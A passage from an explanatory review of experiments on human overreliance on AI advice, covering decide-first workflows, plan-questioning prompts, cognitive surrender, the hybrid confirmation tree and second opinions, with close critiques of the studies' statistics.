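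No doctors took part in these simulations, so the results show how the models' advice changes but not how a doctor would respond to it. A doctor might reject a dangerous suggestion from an AI if she would never have made it herself, but here the AI would seem to confirm a suggestion she had already made.

### How jurors see the order

A hospital may have legal reasons to make doctors decide first, even if doing so doesn't make them more accurate. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient received a blood thinner, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

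Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had interpreted it first without the AI's result and then again with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but by these counts they were 41% more likely.

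Participants may have thought that a second look showed more care, or they may have given the radiologist credit for forming his own opinion first. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who decided first also read the scan twice. Participants also judged a short written case individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who worked on the study, describes a trade-off between lower liability and longer reading times. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they decided first, but that was a single small study. Bernstein also mentions other experiments in which people who knew how often an AI made mistakes were less harsh in judging a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it. Disclosing the AI's error rate would therefore reduce the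 legal risk without changing how anyone reads a scan.

The legal incentive to decide first could harm patients. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had decided first and then overruled a correct AI, but the veterinary radiologists who decided first were somewhat less likely to report what the AI had flagged. If doctors behave the same way, a hospital that adopts double reading to protect itself in court could miss more findings of the kind that lead to lawsuits.

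## Do other forcing functions work, and do they carry over to chatbots?

Some forcing functions that don't ask for a first judgment have reduced overreliance, but part of the benefit may come from the information they give people. The evidence is weaker for generated text, where it is hard to say what a first judgment would be. In recent experiments, people readily accepted wrong answers from a chatbot, but these experiments did not test whether answering first would help.

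### Delays and partial explanations

The simplest forcing function is a delay. Park and colleagues experimented with a deliberately slow algorithm in 2019. According to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, the research behind such delays suggests that postponing a recommendation can improve decisions. But later, in Rastogi and colleagues' larger experiment, extra time alone made almost no difference.

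Designers can also hold back part of the AI's explanation, hoping people will think about its reasoning as they fill the gap. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this with two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

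Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This doesn't fit well with the idea that withholding information makes people think, because overreliance rose as more information was withheld. We would expect the same pattern if people simply catch more mistakes when they have more to check an answer against. The missing information in partial explanations may still have prompted some thought, but a comparison with no explanation can't isolate that effect, because partial explanations also gave people more information.

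People can check the answers in both tasks, as they could with the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Someone who doubts a suggested path can add up the lengths of its links. Explanations helped much less in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations where overreliance is dangerous, as in medical diagnosis. But according to their own results, full explanations would be safer, unless fully explaining a diagnosis persuades doctors more than it helps them spot mistakes.

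People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better, which fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern about inequality.

### Why generated text is a harder case

Making a first judgment takes little effort when the question is whether two faces match, but it takes much more when the task is to write something. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), one task was to turn a 944-word source into a persuasive essay, and the AI's draft was 651 words long. Making people write their own essay first would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

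Even if users did write their own text first, they would learn less from comparing it with the AI's. When a question has one right answer and the user and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But two essays on the same subject will always differ, and both may be good, so a difference between the user's text and the AI's doesn't indicate a mistake.

A chatbot's draft can also be right in most sentences and wrong in one. Users may copy, cut, correct or add to the draft, so researchers can't simply count how often they switch to the AI's answer. Users may have to judge whether the draft addresses their request, which they can't do by checking the facts one at a time.

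### Forcing functions and hallucinated text

Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 employees of the researchers' own company write replies for a human-resources help desk. In each of eight tasks, participants saw a company document averaging about 550 words, a conversation that ended in an employee's question, and a reply suggested by a language model. Four of the suggested replies were accurate, and the other four were hallucinations, here meaning plausible answers that the document didn't support.

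The researchers tested three aids, giving each participant one of them on half of the tasks. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's, which is a two-step workflow for text. Another had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task. The third saw coloured highlights on the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's reply. The paper calls all three forcing functions, although the highlights didn't require participants to do anything.

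Researchers scored each reply without knowing which condition it came from, using six yes/no questions about its accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Replies averaged 5.77 points when the AI was accurate and 4.34 when it hallucinated. None of the aids significantly reduced this gap. The paper lists an overall improvement in quality among its contributions, although that effect was not significant (p = 0.079).

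With 34 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There was also little overreliance to prevent. Participants used some of the AI's text in 92% of their replies when it was accurate, but in only 13% when it was hallucinated, or about 18 replies out of 136. Even if all 18 had scored zero, they would have lowered the average by only about 0.8 points, so much of the 1.43-point gap probably has another cause. The same four questions always came with a hallucinated reply, and they may have been harder. For one of them, the ideal answer was that the agent didn't know and the employee should ask her manager. Participants also had no usable draft for those questions.

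How people used the wrong text is more informative than how often they used it. Some wrote a correct answer and put the AI's contradictory one next to it. One reply about booking hotels for personal trips told the employee that "of course" she could use the corporate credit card, then told her to book with her personal card. Because a person writing a reply can include both her own answer and the AI's, attachment to her own is less likely to keep a wrong answer out than in a diagnosis or face-matching task, where she has to choose between them.

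Another participant, who had to write before seeing the AI's reply, said they did not have the information. This admission did not stop them from submitting a reworded version of the AI's unsupported claim after they saw it.

Ashktorab and colleagues also warn that people who are required to write first may rely on the AI more once the requirement is removed. On tasks without any aid, the write-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), and greater use isn't necessarily harmful, since these figures combine accurate and hallucinated replies. The explanation is at least plausible, as one participant remarked that it is "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch".

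### Making people question an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan before carrying out a request, which gives users something shorter than the full draft to check. Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts that make people examine the plan. Their 214 online participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. They saw a plan and a finished draft, both produced with GPT-4o, and rated how ready the work was. Then they answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The study did not test deciding first, because everyone saw the AI's work before judging anything.

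The Assumptions prompt asked people to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. They could choose from a list or write their own answer. The WhatIf prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. One group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the drafts. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants counted as overreliant if their written feedback accepted the faulty work. This would include someone who noticed the error but didn't mention it, although a bonus for good feedback gave participants a reason to do so.

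Overreliance was lowest with Assumptions and highest with WhatIf. This difference was significant (p = 0.008), and the published effect size implies it was at most about 19 percentage points. No other two groups differed significantly. The paper concludes that Assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but it did not clearly beat the control group, which had no prompt. Overreliance was somewhat higher with WhatIf than in the control group, so part of the significant difference may be due to WhatIf increasing overreliance.

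An appendix seems to reverse the result. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, it reports accuracy across all five tasks as 33% with Assumptions, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with WhatIf. These are probably error rates mislabelled as accuracy, because the same analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results show them doing worse. As error rates, the figures match the main results and suggest that Assumptions cut errors from 52% to 33%. But the appendix gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so the benefit over no prompt remains uncertain.

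### Why helpful prompts may not help

Participants rated the combination of both prompts significantly more helpful than either prompt alone. Ratings for the two single prompts did not differ significantly, although the abstract says that users found WhatIf more helpful. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt, six preferred Assumptions and four preferred WhatIf. The clearest mismatch between perceived helpfulness and effect is therefore for the combination, which participants rated highest although it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

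Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two prompts in a row divide people's attention too much. Participants did report less mental effort with the Assumptions prompt alone than with both prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also think it is easier to spot an assumption in a plan than to imagine how changing one step would affect everything after it.

Another possible reason is that people judge a prompt by how much it makes them think, whether or not they find the error. One interviewee said that WhatIf "made me test the AI's reasoning". But WhatIf directs that effort to the step the user considers most critical. She may carefully examine a sound step while the mistake is in another, and she can't select a step that is missing from the plan.

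The two prompts also gave people different amounts of information. WhatIf used a fixed template, but Assumptions showed possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for every step. People who read these learned something about the plan, as they would from a partial explanation. That extra information could explain the result even if both prompts led to the same kind of thinking. Participants' comments also didn't match the intended kinds of thinking well. People who had Assumptions most often showed signs of testing hypotheses, which WhatIf was meant to encourage, and people who had WhatIf most often showed signs of analysing arguments, which Assumptions was meant to encourage.

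Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people rely less on an AI when they must consider why it might be wrong. None of the designs in that study required people to do this, so the evidence for forcing people to answer questions about AI output is weaker than the citation suggests.

### Cognitive surrender

Most chatbots have no such prompts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and no longer reasoning for oneself. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10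 cents, but it costs 5.

Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65%.

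Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, since people without a chatbot were wrong on 54% of the questions. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 53% of those questions. If access made no difference to those who didn't consult it, only about 27 of every 100 people whom it gave a wrong answer were wrong because of it.

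Average accuracy was about 51% with access to the chatbot and 46% without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be sensible, but they treat the large difference in people's accuracy after right and wrong advice as the sign of surrender. Any advisor people take seriously would produce such a difference. The experiment recorded what people answered and whether they used the chatbot, which is not enough to show that they stopped thinking.

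The same caution applies to the theory built on these results, which adds AI to fast and slow thinking as a "System 3". Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, calls this a third mode of human cognition. The experiments fit that description, but they also fit the ordinary view that people give weight to advice they trust.

Two further experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. One added time pressure, and the other added payment for right answers and feedback on each question. Both changes affected people's accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they consulted it less. The trait did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot's answers once they had asked.

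### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Few of these experiments let people answer "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. The six questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, nearly always got them wrong.

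In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a close repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The table shows the other three experiments, in which some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
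|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request (812 people) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with reminders of the stakes (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
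| Automatically, with reminders of the stakes (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With these payments, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should decline to answer. In the 843-person experiment, the people playing for money lost about half a cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it. Money made people more careful, and they asked for advice less often and got more answers right, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account would predict. But they still declined far less often than people without AI.

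Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little reason to expect wrong advice. Three newer models the researchers tried were often right on every question but the hardest. Someone who gets an answer from a source she trusts should become less willing to say that she doesn't know. In the experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people could consult the AI and had no money at stake. If participants believed the advice, it was reasonable for them to answer, even though they were mistaken to believe it.

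The fall in right answers is better evidence of harm. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% when they had the AI, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed.

The experiments also tested advice on request, a forcing function that chatbots already have because they give no answer until someone asks. In the 843-person experiment, people asked for advice on 88% of the questions when no money was at stake and 76% when it was. They did only slightly better than the people in the separate experiment who saw the advice automatically. Kokje and colleagues' face matchers, who could mostly do the task alone, had asked far less often. Having to ask seems to do little to deter people when they don't know the answer.

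### Would answering first have helped?

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues required people to record an answer before seeing the AI's, though people were free to work one out first. Shaw and Nave varied access to the chatbot, its accuracy, time pressure and rewards. Marcoccia and colleagues varied access, rewards and whether the advice appeared automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with egocentric discounting. The lack of a first judgment could explain part of the difference, because many people had no answer of their own to defend on the film questions.

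If researchers had people answer first, the effect would probably depend on what they wrote. Someone who remembers the colour of the uniform might keep her answer once she has typed it, but someone who typed "I don't know" has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's, and may switch to the AI's as readily as the help-desk participant did. On the reflection test, more than half of the first answers would be wrong, and many would match the chatbot's tempting mistake, so the chatbot would seem to confirm them.

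## What else can a first judgment be used for?

Designers who ask for a first judgment usually expect people to revise it. An organisation could instead leave it unchanged and combine it with the AI's answer, so that neither influences the other. Numerical estimates are easy to combine because a computer can average them, giving more weight to the more accurate source. Averaging doesn't work for yes-or-no answers, so the organisation needs a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagree.

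### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe one such rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's help, and that person's answer is final. Every final answer therefore has at least one human's support, which matters where the law requires human oversight.

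The loan officer in the earlier example judged 67 of 100 applicants correctly, and the AI judged 73 correctly. They agreed on 58 applicants and judged 49 of those correctly. If a colleague who is also right 67% of the time decides the other 42 cases, she will get about 28 right, for a total of 77. When the officer settled the disagreements herself after seeing the AI's advice, the total was only 72 or 73.

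Write p for the accuracy of each person and m for that of the AI. If all their errors are independent,

accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

The first term covers cases where the officer and the AI are both right. In the second, only the officer is right and her colleague confirms her answer. In the third, only the AI is right and the colleague reaches the same answer. The average number of people per case is one plus the share of disagreements, or 1.42 in this example.

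The tree works like a majority vote among three people, with the AI in place of one of them. Berger and colleagues compared it with a three-person vote on six existing datasets about skin cancer, fake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets, so the reason to prefer the tree for these tasks is to keep a human involved in every decision.

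An organisation can also choose which mistakes the tree makes. Most AI classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as a yes. A hospital that worries most about missed tumours can set a low threshold. At the lowest threshold, the AI calls every lesion malignant, and the final answer is "benign" only if both people say so.

### Independent judgments against advice

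In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual practice of showing one person the AI's answer. They reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake hotel reviews and judging news headlines. People saw the advice straight away in some of the original studies and decided first in others. To simulate the tree, the researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI.

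Averaged over all ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 points more accurate than people with advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In individual datasets, the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in four of them the interval included zero.

The tree did better overall because it used more of the AI's right answers. It was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases. The tree therefore improves overall accuracy even though it raises overreliance, if every match with a wrong AI answer is counted. By the break-even rule, it would keep its advantage with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time, if these differences stayed the same. But the advantage disappears if a mistake does three times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

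Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than people who received 11 of these versions, about as accurate as those who received two and less accurate than those who received three. But in three of the 11, people saw only highlighted words or example reviews, without the AI's verdict. The three versions that led to better accuracy than the tree were all from the hotel-review task. People working alone judged 51% of those reviews correctly, so using another person's judgment to settle disagreements was little better than chance.

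### Two failings in how people take advice

Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they favour one answer. Here, people have to tell right advice from wrong when the AI contradicts them. Let H be the switch rate towards right advice and F the switch rate towards wrong advice. The two measures are

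discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice whatever its quality, and a negative c means that she tends to accept it.

The table applies the formulas to the loan officer and to the average rates in the ten datasets. The tie-breakers didn't see the AI's answer, so their rates are how often their answers matched the AI's.

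| Who settled the disagreement | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer, less willing to switch | 40% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Loan officer, more willing to switch | 60% | 45% | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| People with advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Tie-breakers | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

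Berger and colleagues conclude from their model that people don't distinguish well enough between right and wrong advice and don't use advice enough overall. Only the poor discrimination appears in the abstract, but the averages suggest that underuse accounts for more of the tree's advantage, since the tie-breakers' d′ was only slightly higher.

We can check this with the earlier formula that separates switching more from choosing better. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. At the rates in the table, seeing advice improves on people's own judgments by about 4.5 percentage points, while using the tree improves on them by about 8. Roughly three quarters of the difference between these gains comes from the tree choosing the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right. Choosing the AI's answer in every disagreement would also gain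 8 points, so on average the tree did about as well as the AI alone. These figures are approximate because they combine very different tasks and because Berger and colleagues had to infer the switch rates for four datasets by comparing separate groups.

Poor discrimination between right and wrong advice matters more when people and the AI are both good at the task. On one set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. According to the model, people with advice could have matched the tree on this task only by becoming much better at recognising the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, they could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice.

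### The costs and limits of the tree

The tree's main drawback is that a second person had to settle between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This makes the comparison with advice uneven, because the tree uses more human work. An organisation could use that time differently, such as by having a second advised person check the hardest cases, and *Beyond AI advice* doesn't test whether that would work as well.

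The tree's advantage depends heavily on who breaks the ties. For people in the least accurate third, the tree was 17 points better than advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties, but one point worse when the tie-breaker was also from the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest giving senior staff this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers ranked people on the same kind of unaided judgments they used to build the trees, so some of the "most accurate" tie-breakers may just have been lucky.

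When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the case never goes to a tie-breaker. This happened in about 10% of cases in the ten datasets and accounted for more than two fifths of the mistakes that remained after using the tree. Conditional advice misses these mistakes too, because it appears only when the person and the AI disagree.

The loan example assumes independent errors, but real errors overlap. When the first person was right and the AI wrong, tie-breakers agreed with the first person only 47% of the time, although people were right in roughly 69% of all cases. The AI evidently made its mistakes on cases that people also found hard. The tree would be even less useful if the AI saw the person's answer before giving its own. The chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial did see the doctor's diagnoses first, and it often repeated them.

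Nobody in these datasets worked in a tree. Someone who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care, and a tie-breaker who learns which answer came from the AI no longer judges independently. The simulation also needed a yes or no from each AI, but some AIs sometimes gave neither. In the news study, the language model gave neither answer for 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues counted these as wrong. In practice, an organisation would probably send such cases straight to another person. Both papers on the tree appeared as preprints, which don't require peer review.

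### A second opinion as extra advice

An organisation can show a second person's opinion to the original decision maker instead of having the second person settle disagreements. *Does More Advice Help?* tested this in three experiments, with the main measures and analyses registered in advance. Participants read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. They saw the AI's answers from the start, and 15 of the 20 were right. Some also saw a second opinion from another crowdworker, who had judged the reviews without AI.

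In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions lowered overreliance, counted as all answers that matched wrong advice, but raised underreliance. When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations and underreliance rose by 0.14. Accuracy didn't change significantly, which is unsurprising because, by the break-even rule, each extra point of underreliance here cancels three points of reduced overreliance. People took longer with a second opinion and were more confident when they were right.

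The quality of the opinions varied with how often they agreed with the AI. One group saw opinions from workers who had agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews (30%). Even if the AI was right about all six, those workers could have been right about at most 11 reviews, barely better than guessing. Overreliance fell most in this group, but many of the opinions that led people to question the AI must have been wrong.

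A second experiment, with 516 people, compared second opinions labelled as coming from other people with those labelled as coming from another AI. The results were similar under both labels, so the content of the opinions mattered more than their supposed source.

Second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right. So in the third experiment, with 336 people, the researchers let participants choose when to ask for a second opinion, hoping they would do so mainly when the AI was wrong. Among everyone who had this option, the results were much the same as before, except that decisions were no longer slower. Among those who asked at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because people chose whether to ask, and those who did may have differed from the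 control group in ways the researchers couldn't match.

### Choosing how much help to give

A first judgment is also evidence of what a person knows without help, and an AI system could use it to decide how much help to give next. The preprint *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem. According to Harvard's engineering school, the work has since appeared in ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction. The journal version is the 2026 study of exercise choices in which a program decided, case by case, what kind of help to show.

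In one example, Daniel wanted to become more flexible and lose weight, and participants had to choose between yoga, pilates and tai chi on one side and running, dancing and rope skipping on the other. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. It might recommend running to someone who wanted flexibility because running was the most intense exercise he could manage. To reject the advice, participants had to notice that the explanation didn't address his goal.

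The program used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The actions were the four kinds of help, from none to a recommendation with an explanation. The situation included the person's need for cognition, an estimate of their skill, the kind of knowledge the case required, and how reliable the AI was. In the experiments, this last input was whether the AI was right, although Harvard SEAS describes it as the AI's confidence.

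Buçinca and colleagues trained the program on records from earlier participants, who had received the four kinds of help at random. For each situation and kind of help, the program estimated the total reward that would follow, including rewards from later decisions. Because it learned from existing records, the researchers could inspect its choices before anyone used it. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that instead starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of help suits her as she uses it.

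Buçinca and colleagues trained separate versions of the program to maximise accuracy, learning, or both. They measured learning with later questions that people answered without AI. The version trained for accuracy produced the gains described earlier, but the version trained for learning was less successful. It improved learning significantly more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

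The researchers attribute this partly to a weak signal, because people answered the test questions only occasionally, whereas every decision gave the program information about accuracy. They also say the program had few useful options, since they knew of only one kind of AI support, an explanation without a recommendation, that a study had shown to help people learn.

The program did not ask participants for a first judgment before choosing what help to give, although they took a skill test at the start. Asking for a first judgment on each case might show whether people need advice at all, but it would take time and make them do work that the advice might have saved them.

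### Do people learn from advice?

Most research with the judge-advisor design tests whether advice improves the answer to the question at hand. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) ask whether it also improves the judge's first answer to the next question. The student who guessed 150 calories for a bowl of rice might notice over many trials that her advisors' numbers are usually higher. If she then makes a higher first guess for a plate of pasta, she has learned something she can use without an advisor. Schultze and colleagues call this learning a neglected advantage of taking advice.

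Researchers can observe a judge learning from earlier advice only in a two-step workflow. After a few trials, her first judgment may already reflect some of what that advice taught her. Comparing her first and final answers would then understate how much the advice had helped her, and her first judgments would be an unreliable guide to how people perform without AI.

What she learns depends on the advisor. If the advice has a consistent bias, such as overestimating every portion, she may learn that bias. An advisor who gives only a number can teach her the right range for calories but not how to work out the calories in an unfamiliar dish.

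*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) examines incidental learning, which happens as a by-product of getting help with a task. As Buçinca and colleagues summarise the evidence, people don't seem to learn from an AI recommendation that comes with an explanation. They may learn more from the explanation alone, because they have to work out the answer from it. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research in which such help made people more confident, without good reason, that they could do similar tasks in future.

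Trying a problem before getting help may have a similar benefit. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of mathematics teaching by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that AI can help people learn when they first look for a solution themselves. This reason for deciding first is separate from reducing overreliance. A first attempt could be worth making even if it doesn't improve the immediate answer, as long as it makes the person better at the task later. Most experiments on deciding first couldn't detect that benefit because they never tested people on new cases without AI.

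Berger and colleagues suggest that the confirmation tree may protect people's skills, since everyone in it continues to judge cases unaided. But people learn little from practice without feedback, and they can't learn from an AI answer they never see. An organisation could show them the answer once the decision is final, which would keep their judgments on that case independent. Over time, though, their judgments might come to resemble the AI's, and people and the AI would then share more mistakes, which the tree can't catch.
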